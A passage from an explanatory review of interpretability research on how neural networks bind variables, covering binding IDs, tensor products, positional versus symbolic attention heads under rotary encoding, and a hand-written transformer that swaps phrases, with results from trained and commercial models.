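The last model received all the token vectors joined end to end and passed them through four blocks of ordinary neurons. It reached 100% accuracy in all five training runs, and role-token bias lowered its flip rate much as it lowered the transformer's. Its main disadvantage was slower training. It needed about 40,000 steps to reach top accuracy, while the transformer needed about 20,000.

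Li and Webb repeated parts of the study with a binding task. The model read two entity-attribute pairs and then one of the entities again, as in "Ann key Bob map Bob", and had to give the matching attribute. This time they averaged the activations at the last token separately for questions about the first and second entity. Swapping these averages should make the model give the other entity's attribute. The flip rate was 100% for both the transformer and an eight-block MLP. The rate was 23% with a vocabulary of 5 and close to 100% with all larger vocabularies. It fell to 44% when each token appeared only as an entity or only as an attribute in training.

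Patching suggested that two first-layer heads in the transformer determined which pair the question was about. Heads in several later layers then retrieved the attribute. Li and Webb interpret the output of the two first-layer heads as a binding ID.

An induction head could also solve this task, because the answer always follows the earlier occurrence of the last token. Matching on the token alone wouldn't explain the flips, since the token stays the same. But the pointer arithmetic that Olsson and colleagues described in GPT-2 would explain them, because the residual stream at the second "Bob" would contain the position of the first "Bob", which is 3. Replacing the 3 with a 1 would flip the answer to "key". The first entity is always at position 1 and the second at position 3, so the experiment can't distinguish a binding ID from a position.

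How the MLP does the binding is still unknown, but one candidate is the tensor product. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks develop tensor product representations without being designed to. One of their examples is a recurrent network that reads a list of letters, such as Q M Z, compresses it into a single vector and then writes the list backwards. The network has no attention, so the vector has to contain both the letters and their order.

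McCoy and colleagues trained a second model to imitate the vector, using only the formula

W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Each f is the vector of a filler (here a letter), each r is the vector of its role (here its place in the list), and ⊗ is the tensor product. W stretches and rotates the result, and b shifts it. The imitation was then given to the part of the original network that writes the answer. If the answer stays the same, the formula has captured the information that part needs.

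The networks' behavior changed little or not at all. This was true of MLPs, recurrent networks and transformers trained on lists, and of representations in seven large language models. When McCoy and colleagues edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" to another role, the network behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The formula also worked for combinations of words and roles that were missing from the data used to fit it, so the networks probably don't learn a separate code for every combination.

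These results support Li and Webb's claim that binding doesn't require attention, but they don't show that the MLP in the ABA task uses tensor products, because nobody has fitted the formula to that model.

### What a high flip rate proves

A flip rate of 100% is good evidence that the model represents the rule in much the same way for all tokens, and that this representation affects the answer. Averaging removes most of the information about particular tokens, and the test prompts contain new combinations. A flip also requires one specific answer, so merely damaging the activations wouldn't be enough. Rates near 50% are harder to interpret, because a model that picked one of the last two tokens at random would also flip about half the time.

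But a high flip rate doesn't show that the model has variables in Marcus's sense. With two rules and five tokens, the model only has to decide whether to copy the fourth token or the fifth. A model with a simple internal switch between these two options would have a flip rate of 100%, even without a variable A that it could attach to a token anywhere in a text and look up later.

The test is weaker still for the MLP. In a transformer, Li and Webb change only the third token's stream, so the information still has to reach the final token and affect the choice there. The MLP has no separate streams, so they add the difference to its entire hidden vector in every block. Just before the output, that vector may already contain the decision, so the flips might come from changing the decision directly rather than changing a symbol that leads to it. Applying the change in one block at a time would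 help distinguish these two explanations.

Fixed inputs also give the MLP an advantage it wouldn't have in ordinary text. It has separate weights for each input position, so what it learns about the first and third positions doesn't help if the same pattern appears at the tenth and twelfth. A transformer's attention uses the same weights at every position, even in the variant with separate MLP weights for each position. Li and Webb's results show that attention is unnecessary when every role has a fixed position. They don't show whether an MLP could learn the same rule if the examples varied in number, had filler words between them or started at different places.

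The experiments also don't test what happens when a variable gets a new value or when the examples contradict each other. Yang and colleagues used longer prompts, with up to ten examples, but their format was also fixed.

### Does a network need built-in symbols?

The debate is older than Marcus's experiment. In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". Symbolic systems have this property by construction, because the same symbols can fill either role. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the neural networks of their time lacked it and were therefore not viable models of the mind. Marcus later argued that networks need primitive symbolic operations to learn even simple relations such as "same".

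Yang and colleagues think that their findings support one part of this position and contradict another. Llama seems to develop a form of symbol processing to solve the task, which fits the view that abstract reasoning requires it. But nobody built these heads into the model, so the symbols don't have to be innate. This second conclusion is more secure. The results of Geiger and colleagues also support it, and the MLP results suggest that a task this simple doesn't require even the transformer's helpful features.

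Griffiths, Lake and colleagues draw a different lesson in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025; published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026). They say that logic or grammar can accurately describe the problem a mind solves even if the procedure it uses to solve it involves no symbols. People's ability to combine ideas in new ways used to count as evidence that the procedure is symbolic, but they argue that this evidence is no longer enough because modern networks now do many of the same things. Defending symbolic procedures therefore requires either new kinds of evidence or an explanation of how networks implement symbols.

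The three-stage circuit is a partial explanation of that kind. (Taylor Webb is an author of this paper and both studies of ABA patterns, so the three don't represent independent camps.) In a purely symbolic system, A would be represented the same way whether it stood for "ks" or "iac". In Llama, the representation is only nearly the same, because some token identity leaks into it. Both sides of the disagreement can accept this, one as an imperfect implementation of symbols and the other as an approximation to them.

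Marcus's more recent case rests largely on reliability. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus argue that scaling isn't enough, citing large models' persistent problems with symbolic reasoning, and recommend combining networks with explicit symbolic components. Noema's *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* describes an opposing tradition, which holds that networks can learn to manipulate symbols from examples. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, a blog post prompted by AI's progress on long-standing mathematical problems, goes further and argues that people also have to learn classical symbol manipulation, with effort, rather than being born with it. AI's progress on these problems makes it hard to maintain that large models can't reason reliably with symbols at all, but it doesn't show that they do so as efficiently as people.

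The case for built-in symbols still looks strongest on data efficiency. Marcus's infants heard 16 short sentences, three times each. Li and Webb's models memorized their data when they had 200 prompts and needed about 100,000 to reach a flip rate of 100%. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the infants already had seven months of experience and the models started untrained. Llama needed only two examples after pretraining, but its pretraining was enormous. Griffiths and colleagues put the training data of large language models at trillions of words and a human learner's at 10 to 100 million, and note that models trained on human-sized amounts are much less impressive.

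Griffiths and colleagues suggest that this gap could be narrowed by meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small learning problems and gets better at learning new ones. Li and Webb's task has this form, since every prompt has new tokens and a rule to infer from one example. This may be why diversity mattered so much. When the same tokens keep the same roles, a model can do well by remembering them and gets little practice at working out a rule.

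## Following a chain by position or by symbol

The programs and stories so far linked their steps mostly by name, but instructions can also link them by position, as in "see two lines up". An attention head following a name has to find a particular symbol wherever it appears, while a head following "two lines up" has to find a particular position, whatever symbol is there. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to measure which of these a head is doing.

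### Attention that stays and attention that moves

Suppose a head gives 0.7 of its attention to "map" in position 1 and 0.2 to "key" in position 2, and we then swap the two words. The head acts positionally if position 1 still gets 0.7, and symbolically if the 0.7 moves with "map" to position 2. Formally, a positional head's attention logits (the scores before the softmax) depend only on the position, and a symbolic head's depend only on the token. Both definitions describe a head on one input, so the same head can act positionally in one text and symbolically in another.

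Real heads are rarely pure cases, so Urrutia and colleagues grade them. They divide the text into blocks, average the attention within each block, and swap two blocks at a time. Let (a, b) be the attention to the two places before a swap and (a′, b′) the attention to the same places afterwards. Then

positional score = average of cos((a′, b′), (a, b))

symbolic score = average of cos((a′, b′), (b, a))

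where cos is the cosine similarity. The averages give more weight to swaps between blocks that received very different amounts of attention. In the example, a perfectly positional head has a positional score of 1 and a symbolic score of 0.53, because (0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7) still point in fairly similar directions. If the weights were 0.9 and 0.01, its symbolic score would be only 0.02.

A head with uniform attention scores 1 on both measures. Urrutia and colleagues prove that only such a head can be both fully positional and fully symbolic. If a head is positional, "map" in position 1 has the same logit as "key" would have there. If it is also symbolic, "key" has the same logit in position 1 as in position 2. So "map" in position 1 and "key" in position 2 have equal logits, and the same argument works for any other two tokens. The argument leaves out the final token's attention to itself.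 For heads that are nearly positional and nearly symbolic, the variance of the logits is at most the mean squared change from replacing a token plus the mean squared change from moving it.

Urrutia and colleagues applied the scores to five small models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2 families. The text had 256 sentences such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person. In Gemma 2 2B, heads in early layers were mostly positional and heads in late layers mostly symbolic. Symbolic behavior dominated when the answer was in the first sentence and gradually gave way to positional behavior as the answer moved towards the last.

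### Two tasks with the same chain

Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, then trained small transformers on two tasks that differ only in how one step leads to the next. Here is a shortened example of each:

```
Number task:  a   b   c   d   3   3   2   1
Letter task:  a3  b7  c1  d5  eb  fc  ge  hg
```

Both tasks start from the last token. In the number task, each number is how many places to step back. The 1 leads to the 2, the 2 to the 3 in fifth place, and that 3 to the answer, "b". In the letter task, each pair is a single token, and its second letter matches the first letter of the next pair to visit. So "hg" leads to "ge", "ge" to "eb", and "eb" to the answer, "b7". Both chains visit the same positions in three hops.

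The real inputs required one to four hops and had 17 tokens: eight possible answers, eight tokens with instructions, and the final query. Urrutia and colleagues trained one model for each task on 432,000 sequences. Both models had 12 layers with one head per layer, which made it easy to attribute an operation to a head.

From the attention patterns on correctly solved inputs, they described three operations:

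- **Index** looks back the given number of places from each number. If it finds a letter there, it replaces the number with that letter. Otherwise it changes nothing.
- **Retrieval** replaces each two-letter pair with the earlier pair that it points to.
- **Reflexive** leaves every token as it is, so an answer found early can pass through the remaining layers.

Applying Index or Retrieval three times solves the examples:

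| Layer | Last four tokens, number task | Last four tokens, letter task |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 3 2 1 | eb fc ge hg |
| After one | b c 2 1 | b7 c1 eb ge |
| After two | b c b 1 | b7 c1 b7 eb |
| After three | b c b b | b7 c1 b7 b7 |

For a chain of h hops, the answer is the last token of

Reflexive¹²⁻ʰ(Indexʰ(input))

with Retrieval in place of Index for the letter task. The two operations differ in what they copy. Index only ever moves an answer, much as the small model in the dereferencing experiment moved its number from line to line. Retrieval also moves pointers, so the last position holds "ge" and "eb" before it holds "b7". These descriptions rest on attention patterns alone, without patching.

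### When the heads become pure

Both scores started high in every layer, because a model with random weights spreads its attention almost evenly. During training, heads became pure, meaning one score stayed high while the other fell. In both tasks, accuracy reached its maximum only once the heads were pure. The letter task needed only symbolic heads. The number task used positional heads for Index and symbolic heads for Reflexive. The model happened to learn a symbolic form of Reflexive, which could in principle be positional too.

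The number model learned one-hop problems first, then two, three and four hops. Its positional heads also appeared in steps, which makes sense if every extra hop needs another layer that can do Index. The letter model learned all four lengths at nearly the same time. Urrutia and colleagues attribute this to the last-layer head, which every answer depends on and which was the last to become symbolic. The timing fits this explanation, but with only one training run per task, it can't rule out others.

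### Position as a rotation

Both models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), as do Llama, Gemma and many other language models. In the simplest case, each query and key is an arrow in a plane, and RoPE turns the arrow at position p by p times a fixed angle θ. Take a key that starts at angle α and stands at position j, and a query that starts at angle β and stands at position n. If both have length 1, their logit is

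cos(β − α + (n − j)θ)

The logit depends on the positions only through the distance n − j. A full-sized head has many such planes and adds up their logits. In the standard version, θ ranges from 1 radian (57°) per token in the fastest plane to about 1/10,000 of a radian in the slowest.

A single plane is enough for Index. All keys point in the same direction, say α = 0, so the head can't distinguish one token from another. The query for the number r starts at β = −rθ, which makes the logit cos((n − j − r)θ). The logit is 1 exactly r places back and usually lower elsewhere. For example, if θ is 30°, the logit for the query "3" is 1 three places back, 0.87 at two and four, and 0.5 at one and five. The value matrix passes letters on and blocks numbers, so a number changes only when the head attends to a letter. In the trained model, the keys and queries of an early layer had a similar arrangement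 in the plane that contributed most to its attention.

For Retrieval, each direction stands for a letter, and eight letters can be spaced 45° apart. Each key vector points in the direction of its pair's first letter, and each query vector points in the direction of its pair's second letter. If θ is zero, a match has a logit of 1 and a neighboring letter has a logit of 0.71, at any distance. Any other θ adds an unwanted rotation that grows with distance, so Retrieval needs a very small θ.

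A purely symbolic head can't do the number task, because swapping two letters changes the right answer but not the head's output. A purely positional head fails at Retrieval for a similar reason. There is an exception if a large enough MLP follows the head, because the head's output is a blend of all the tokens and the MLP can pick out the matching one. Urrutia and colleagues consider this case rather artificial.

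In 2025 they tested the role of the angle by training one-layer models with a single head and a single plane. The models failed to look up a position when the angle was small and failed to look up a symbol when it was large. Large models show a similar division. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) found that Gemma 7B relied mostly on its slow planes, which the paper links to matching by meaning. The exceptions included a first-layer head that always attends to the previous token and a last-layer head that attends to its own position, both of which used the fastest planes.

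In Gemma 2 2B, however, Urrutia and colleagues found positional behavior at moderately high rotation speeds and nearly uniform attention at the highest. They averaged over whole sentences, which may explain the difference. A plane that turns 1 radian per token completes a circle in about six tokens, so the average would hide any preference for one token over the next.

Some lookups need to match by both symbol and position. When "Bob has the map" comes early in a story and "Bob has the lamp" comes later, a head looking up what Bob has now must match Bob and prefer the later mention. Urrutia and colleagues prove that neither a purely positional nor a purely symbolic head can do this with arbitrary symbols, but a head with two planes can. One plane has θ = 0 and matches the symbol. The other turns very slowly and adds a small bonus for recent positions. The bonus has to stay smaller than the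 penalty for a wrong symbol, or the head would attend to whatever came last. Trained models with two planes learned the task when the second angle was small enough, and models with one plane did not. This is one way for a transformer to use a variable's new value while the old one is still in the text.

The symbol and the position can also interfere, because RoPE encodes both partly as angles. A letter that is 45° off can look like a match if its distance turns it 45° the other way. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding* (Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that combines the two, such as finding the character three places to the left of "z". A transformer was 11% accurate with RoPE and 95% accurate with an encoding in which content sets only the arrows' lengths and position sets their angles.

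### Why lookup by position degrades sooner

Urrutia and colleagues define discrepancy as the gap between the highest and second-highest logits. If it is zero, the head can't distinguish the right token from a competitor.

For Index, two limits apply. The position next to the right one has a logit of cos θ, so the gap is at most 1 − cos θ, and θ can't be too small. But a large θ soon brings the arrow back to where it started. With θ at 30°, a position 12 places beyond the right one has a logit of exactly 1 too. Choosing an angle that never repeats exactly doesn't help much. Take the n + 1 angles 0, θ, 2θ, …, nθ and divide the circle into n equal arcs. Two of the angles must share an arc, so some number of steps t, no larger than n, brings the arrow within 2π/n of its starting point. Since 1 − cos x is at most x²/2, a competitor t steps away has a logit within

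2π²/n²

of the right one. The gap therefore shrinks with the square of the length.

The main risk in Retrieval is confusing the correct letter with a neighboring letter far back in the text, where the unwanted rotation nθ almost cancels the angle ω between the two letters. The gap is then at most 1 − cos(ω − nθ). It shrinks slowly with distance when θ is tiny and doesn't shrink at all when θ = 0.

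Urrutia and colleagues took angles of 0.8 radians for Index and 0.0027 for Retrieval from their trained models. With these angles and eight letters, the limits are about 0.07 for Index and 0.26 for Retrieval at 17 tokens, and 0.002 and 0.13 at 100 tokens. A head can compensate for a small gap by multiplying all its logits. To give the right token ten times the weight of its closest competitor at 100 tokens, it would have to multiply them by at least 1,170 for Index and 18 for Retrieval.

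The same geometry can make the middle of a text the hardest place to look up by position. When θ is small, the positions around the right one have almost the same logit and take some of its attention. A position in the middle has such neighbors on both sides, while one at either end has them on only one. Urrutia and colleagues proved that this gives a U-shaped curve for Index and saw the same shape in the accuracy of their one-head models. This pattern resembles the blurred positional retrieval of entities in the middle of long lists, although that mechanism seems to use order numbers rather than distances between tokens.

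Lookup by symbol can also fail in long texts. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head with a single rotating plane can't keep its attention on one token if the text is long enough. Over 128,000 tokens, even the slowest standard plane makes about two full turns. When they turned off the rotation in the slowest quarter of the planes, a 2-billion-parameter model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) fell slightly on one dataset, from 4.46 to 4.44. They tested this only with texts of up to about 8,000 tokens.

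### Tests on longer inputs

Urrutia and colleagues tested their trained models by adding extra symbols at the start of the input. The chain itself didn't change, and the models could ignore the extra symbols. The letter model stayed over 90% accurate on inputs of up to 850 tokens, about 50 times the training length. The number model barely generalized.

The direction fits the theory, but the single-plane formulas don't describe the trained models closely. With the values above, the limit for Retrieval falls to zero at about 290 tokens, where the letter model was still doing well. The model has many planes, and a competitor that looks right in one of them may look wrong in the others.

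Many planes can also help lookup by position. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, trained a single RoPE head to copy the token one place before the query, on inputs of 8 to 16 tokens. At 48 tokens it was still 83% accurate. The head still attended most to the right token, but the softmax spread more of its attention over the others. With a separate learned vector for each position instead of RoPE, accuracy at 48 tokens fell to about 7%, close to chance. A model with two layers of four RoPE heads copied the token three places back with 100% accuracy at 48 tokens.

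So lookup by position doesn't have to fail as soon as the input grows. The number task is harder, because each head must handle many different distances and a four-hop chain needs four correct lookups. Its training inputs also had a fixed length, so nothing taught the model to ignore tokens more than 16 places back. These differences may explain much of the gap between the two results.

Urrutia and colleagues also gave one-hop versions of both tasks to GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, with reasoning turned off. The accuracies were:

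| Length of list | GPT 5.4, number / letter | GPT 5.5, number / letter | Claude Sonnet 3.7, number / letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.55 / 0.87 | 0.40 / 0.92 |
| 32 | 0.45 / 0.99 | 0.23 / 0.96 | 0.15 / 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.08 / 0.85 | 0.07 / 0.66 | 0.06 / 0.86 |
| 300 | 0.06 / 0.40 | 0.04 / 0.50 | 0.05 / 0.80 |

All three models did much better on letters than on numbers in long lists, but this is weaker support for the theory than it looks. Models were included only if they reached 85% on the letter task at length 16, with no such requirement for the number task. GPT 5.5 and Claude already did badly with numbers at length 12, so long inputs can't fully explain the difference. The prompts' examples also suggest that the numbers could point anywhere in the list. If so, longer lists required the models to count further back, whereas the small models' hops stayed the same length.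 The companies don't publish these models' architectures, so it isn't known whether they use RoPE in the way the theory assumes.

### What one head per layer leaves out

One operation can be spread across several heads in a layer, in which case the scores of individual heads may explain little about how the model works. Singh and colleagues saw this in a task where the query determined which of two distances to use. A single head learned to do both. With two heads, the model was just as accurate, but neither head's average keys and queries explained the lookup at the longer distance. Dividing the same number of planes among more heads also made attention less concentrated. At 48 tokens, the peak weight fell from 0.69 with one head to 0.30 with four.

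Urrutia and colleagues report that even with one head per layer, some models learned shortcuts that cover several hops in a single layer. They expect these shortcuts to help with longer chains but to make the models less reliable on longer inputs. The small vocabularies limited how far they could test this, because longer hops need more numbers and longer chains need more letters.

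## Swapping two phrases with a transformer written by hand

Training set the weights of most of the models so far, so researchers had to infer how they work. It is also possible to start with an algorithm and write weights that carry it out. We then know in advance what each head does, and the question becomes whether trained models do anything similar. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, took this approach with a task they call templatic generation. (The first author is the same Smolensky who introduced tensor products for binding.)

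In templatic generation, the prompt contains one example of a pattern and a new question that follows it. The example might turn "the program was translated by a compiler" into "translated (a compiler, the program)". If the new question is "my big dog was chased by a small black cat", the answer is "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". The phrases vary in length, so a model has to find where each one starts and ends before moving it. Most of the test prompts use meaningless tokens, so knowledge of English doesn't help.

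The main case in the paper is called Swap. The example is Q B C V D E A D E V B C, and the new question is Q F G V J K L A. Here Q marks the start of a question and A the start of an answer. The example's answer exchanges the phrases on either side of V, so the new answer should be J K L V F G. The template is

Q x V y A y V x

where x and y stand for phrases of any length.

An induction head could do part of this. After J it would predict K, because K followed J in the question. But the token after V in the answer should be F, and F has never followed V in the prompt.

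### Labeling the prompt

The network first runs a program called PARSE, which gives each token a region, a field and a label for whether it starts a field. A field is a place in the template, so it plays the part of a role, and the tokens in it are the filler. The regions and fields for Swap are:

| Region | Tokens | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| Example question | Q B C V D E | Q x x V y y |
| Example answer | A D E V B C | A y y V x x |
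| New question | Q F G V J K L | Q x x V y y y |
| New answer | A | A |

The network represents a phrase as a unit by giving all its tokens the same field label. The actual labels are numbers. Every token starts with its own position as its label, and by the end x is 2 and y is 5, the positions where the two phrases first begin.

PARSE assigns the labels in six steps:

1. It finds the regions. The first token starts the example question, and the next Q starts the new question. Each A starts an answer.
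2. It finds the fixed tokens of the template. The rules of the task don't allow a phrase in the new question to reuse tokens from the example's phrases. A token that occurs in both questions must therefore be fixed, like V.
3. It matches the example's answer to its question. The D in the answer takes the field label of the D in the question, and so on.
4. It finds the phrases in the new question. B comes right after Q in the example question and F comes right after Q in the new one, so F takes B's label. J takes D's label because both come right after V.
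5. It extends each label to the rest of the phrase. G takes its label from F, K takes its label from J, and L takes its label from K.
6. It marks a token as the start of a field if the token before it has a different label.

In step 5, a label moves only one position at a time, so the network repeats the layers for that step until nothing changes. It extends the region labels in the same way. Step 2 requires attention to later positions. To identify the first V as fixed, the network has to compare it with the V in the new question, 12 positions later. A language model that predicts the next token can't attend to later positions.

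### Continuing a phrase or starting the next one

A second program, GEN, then writes the answer one token at a time, using two main operations. *Continue* copies the token that followed the current one in the new question, unless that token starts a field. This is an induction step with an extra condition. If *continue* finds nothing to copy, *next field* finds the field that came after the current one in the example answer, then copies the first token of that field from the new question.

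| Last token | Operation | Reason | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Next field | y comes after A in the example answer, and the new y starts with J | J |
| J | Continue | K follows J in the new question | K |
| K | Continue | L follows K in the new question | L |
| L | Next field | V comes after y in the example answer | V |
| V | Next field | x comes after V in the example answer, and the new x starts with F | F |
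| F | Continue | G follows F in the new question | G |

The extra condition matters in the fifth row, where plain induction would copy J again because J follows V in the new question. Since J starts a field, *continue* doesn't apply and the network goes on to x.

Some templates add fixed words that occur only in the answer, such as "was" and "by" when an active sentence becomes passive. The new question doesn't contain these words, so another rule copies them from the example answer.

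GEN also depends on a shortcut that ordinary language models lack. After choosing a token, the network passes the whole final state of that position to the next position. This state includes the field label, which indicates that the J just written belongs to y. An ordinary model passes on only the token and would have to compute the field again.

### A rule as an attention head

PARSE has 24 rules and GEN has seven, including those that only do bookkeeping, such as recording the previous token. Each rule has a condition and an action. Programs made of such rules are called production systems, and several well-known models of human thinking use them. Smolensky and colleagues kept each rule simple enough for a single attention head to carry out, and gave each rule its own layer with one head.

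Let N be the position the network is updating and n the position it reads from. The rule for *continue* is then:

- **Condition:** previous token[n] = token[N], region[n] = new question, and start[n] = no
- **Action:** token[N] := token[n], field[N] := field[n], region[N] := new answer, start[N] := no, and continued[N] := yes

The last part of the action keeps the *next field* rules from running as well. (The full program also compares the fields and checks whether the network is parsing or generating.)

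The condition becomes the query and the key, and the action becomes the value. Suppose the network has just written J. The query contains the labels that a suitable position must have, and each key contains the labels that its position does have:

| Vector | Previous token | Region | Starts a field | Labels that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query at the J in the answer | J | New question | No | |
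| Key at the J in the question | V | New question | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| Key at K | J | New question | No | 3 of 3 |
| Key at L | K | New question | No | 2 of 3 |

The head attends to K because all three labels match. The value at K contains the token K, the field y, the region "new answer", "no" for starting a field, and "yes" for having continued. The head writes these into the stream at the J, and the next position starts from there.

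Each variable has its own block of neurons, called a register. The neuron for the variable's current value is 1, and the others are 0. The dot product of a query and a key therefore counts the labels that match. The query matrix contains an identity matrix that copies the current token's register into the query's register for the previous token. A bias vector, which is the same at every position, supplies constants such as "new question". The software had 41 registers of 96 neurons, so each vector contained 3,936 numbers.

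Separate registers are the simplest case of a tensor product, with role vectors like (1, 0) and (0, 1). Smolensky and colleagues show that the rules would also work if each role were spread over all the neurons, as long as the role vectors are orthogonal and have length 1. This matters for comparisons with trained models, which are unlikely to keep each variable in its own set of neurons.

### One source and one value

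The network differs from a standard transformer in how it attends and how it writes. It divides the number of matches by the number of labels in the query, instead of using a softmax, and attends only where the result is exactly 1. A softmax would give K the most weight in the example above, but would also mix in some of L and the other partial matches. If several positions match perfectly, the head reads the leftmost one, unless the rule specifies the rightmost. If none match perfectly, it writes nothing.

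Each variable can also have only one value at a time. The network doubles what the head sends, adds it to the stream and then keeps only the largest entry in each register. For example, suppose the field register has three neurons, one each for x, y and V. If the register contains y (0, 1, 0) and the head sends V (0, 0, 1), the sum is (0, 1, 2). The network changes this to (0, 0, 1), so V replaces y. In a standard transformer, the sum would still contain some of y unless the head also sent something to cancel it.

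The network has no MLP layers because it only has to move tokens and labels for Swap and similar tasks. It doesn't have to turn one token into another, as it would to add two numbers.

The compiled network answered nine illustrative prompts correctly, including Swap, a change from active to passive voice and a rule of logic. It also got the first 1,000 examples right in each of four test sets. But the task has restrictions that make parsing easier. No token can occur twice in a question or answer, so a prompt about multiplying fractions had to use different symbols for each pair of parentheses. Templates also can't contain other templates. Smolensky and colleagues report preliminary work on nested functions, where the network would have to reduce swap(twice(a b), swap(c, d)) to d c a b a b. They plan to have it alternate between copying parts that are still too complex to evaluate and evaluating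 those that are simple enough.

### What the rules can compute

With a different set of rules, the same kind of network can in principle carry out any computation. Smolensky and colleagues prove this by showing that the network can imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can run any algorithm. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. At each step, the current symbol and the machine's internal state determine what it writes, which state it enters and whether it moves left or right.

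In the network, each position stands for a square of the tape. Its variables store the symbol, the machine's state and whether the machine is currently at that square. Five rules are enough for each instruction:

1. Write the new symbol and state, and record the direction of the move.
2. If the move is to the left, mark the square on the left as current.
3. If the move is to the right, mark the square on the right as current.
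4. Remove the mark from the old square.
5. Copy the new state to every position.

The network repeats the rules until none applies. In a second version, the input includes the machine's instructions, one per position. The first rule uses attention to find the instruction that matches the current state and symbol. A single block of five layers can therefore run any program, if it can repeat as often as necessary.

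This result doesn't apply directly to ordinary language models. The construction needs attention in both directions and an unlimited number of repetitions, while a standard model has a fixed number of layers for each token it generates. Smolensky and colleagues also address "computability, and not learnability", as the abstract of the published version puts it. They prove that suitable weights exist, but training might never produce them.

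### RASP, Tracr and Transformer Programs

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav wrote programs for transformers before Smolensky and colleagues did. Their programming language RASP, introduced in 2021, has operations that correspond to the parts of a transformer. The "select" operation compares two sequences to determine which positions attend to which, and "aggregate" averages the values at the selected positions. Other operations work on each position separately, as an MLP does.

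In the online appendices to their published paper (2025), Smolensky and colleagues explain how a RASP program reverses "abcde". With positions counted from 0, position i needs the letter at position length − i − 1, so the program must first find the length. In the first layer, every position attends equally to all five positions, and the values are 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere. The average is 1/5, which the MLP converts to the length, 5, and uses to compute the opposite positions, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the second layer, each position attends to its opposite and copies the letter there, which gives "edcba".

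RASP was at first only a way to describe computations. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns many RASP programs into transformer weights. Researchers can test interpretability methods on these compiled models, because a wrong explanation of one is easy to catch.

*Learning Transformer Programs*, by Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), goes in the opposite direction by training a transformer under constraints that allow it to be translated into a Python program. The residual stream consists of separate variables, and each head reads one variable for its query, one for its key and one for its value. The main type of head attends to exactly one position. The method worked for simpler tasks, but the models had trouble with long inputs and often learned needlessly long programs.

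The network that runs Swap is close to this design, except that people wrote its rules. A single head in it can also check several variables. The *continue* rule compares three, while a head in a Transformer Program compares one variable with one other. RASP programs can also combine conditions, but Tracr can't compile those that do.

Another difference is that a variable in Tracr stores the result of a step in the program, such as the list of opposite positions, while a variable in the Swap network stores a property of a token, such as the phrase it belongs to. Any later rule can read or change that property. This makes the Swap network easier to compare with trained models, where researchers have found similar information stored with tokens. Smolensky and colleagues point out that binding IDs resemble their region labels.

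### Trained models on the same task

Smolensky and colleagues also tested 12 pretrained models, all now long out of date, with 100 prompts each in September and October 2024. GPT-4 did best, with 75% correct, followed by Llama 3.1 405B with 60% and GPT-4o with 57%. The reasoning model o1-preview got only 18%, while the smaller o1-mini got 45%, so the scores may partly reflect how well the models followed the required format.

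GPT-4's errors depended mostly on the number of phrases. Its accuracy was 97% with two phrases of one token each, but 62% with three phrases and 23% with ten. Longer phrases lowered accuracy much less, and it was still 89% when each phrase had ten tokens. Giving four examples instead of one raised accuracy on the standard test from 75% to 96%. It is hard to explain why GPT-4 made no mistakes when every phrase had three tokens, since those prompts had as many phrases as the standard test. Equal lengths may have made the phrase boundaries easier to find.

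The models that Smolensky and colleagues trained from scratch are more informative about learning. They used about 280,000 prompts with one, two or four phrases, each one, two or four tokens long. The phrases consisted of lowercase pairs of letters. Uppercase pairs occurred only in simple prompts that asked the model to repeat a single token. The table compares some of the trained models with the hand-written network:

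| Model | Familiar kinds of prompts | Phrases of 7 tokens | 7 phrases | Uppercase tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written network | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-style transformer | 99.97% | 69% | 22% | 0.7% |
| The same without MLPs | 99.9% | 71% | 33% | 0.7% |
| Mamba, which doesn't use attention | 91% | 0% | 7% | 1.4% |
| LSTM with attention | 64% | 0% | 0.7% | 0% |

The transformer without MLPs did at least as well as the standard one when the phrases were longer and when there were more of them, which fits the claim that attention alone is enough for the task. But both transformers almost always failed when the phrases used uppercase tokens, so what they learned was tied to particular tokens. The hand-written network's rules apply to any token, because they only check whether two tokens are the same. A transformer can represent such rules, as the first row shows, but ordinary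 training on this data did not produce them.

### The Semi-formal Transformer

One response is to build some of the rules' structure into a model and let it learn the rest. Smolensky and colleagues propose a design for this, the Semi-formal Transformer, which divides the residual stream into a formal part and an ordinary part. It has two kinds of heads:

- **Formal heads** are the only ones that can write to the formal part, where each variable has a single value. During training, a penalty pushes each formal head to attend to one position at a time.
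- **Ordinary heads** work as usual and write only to the ordinary part.

Both kinds of head can read the whole stream, while MLPs work only on the ordinary part. A formal head could therefore use information the rest of the model has computed about a text to select a phrase, then move it unchanged. Developers could also program some formal heads in advance with operations useful in a particular field, and the rest of the model would learn when to use them.

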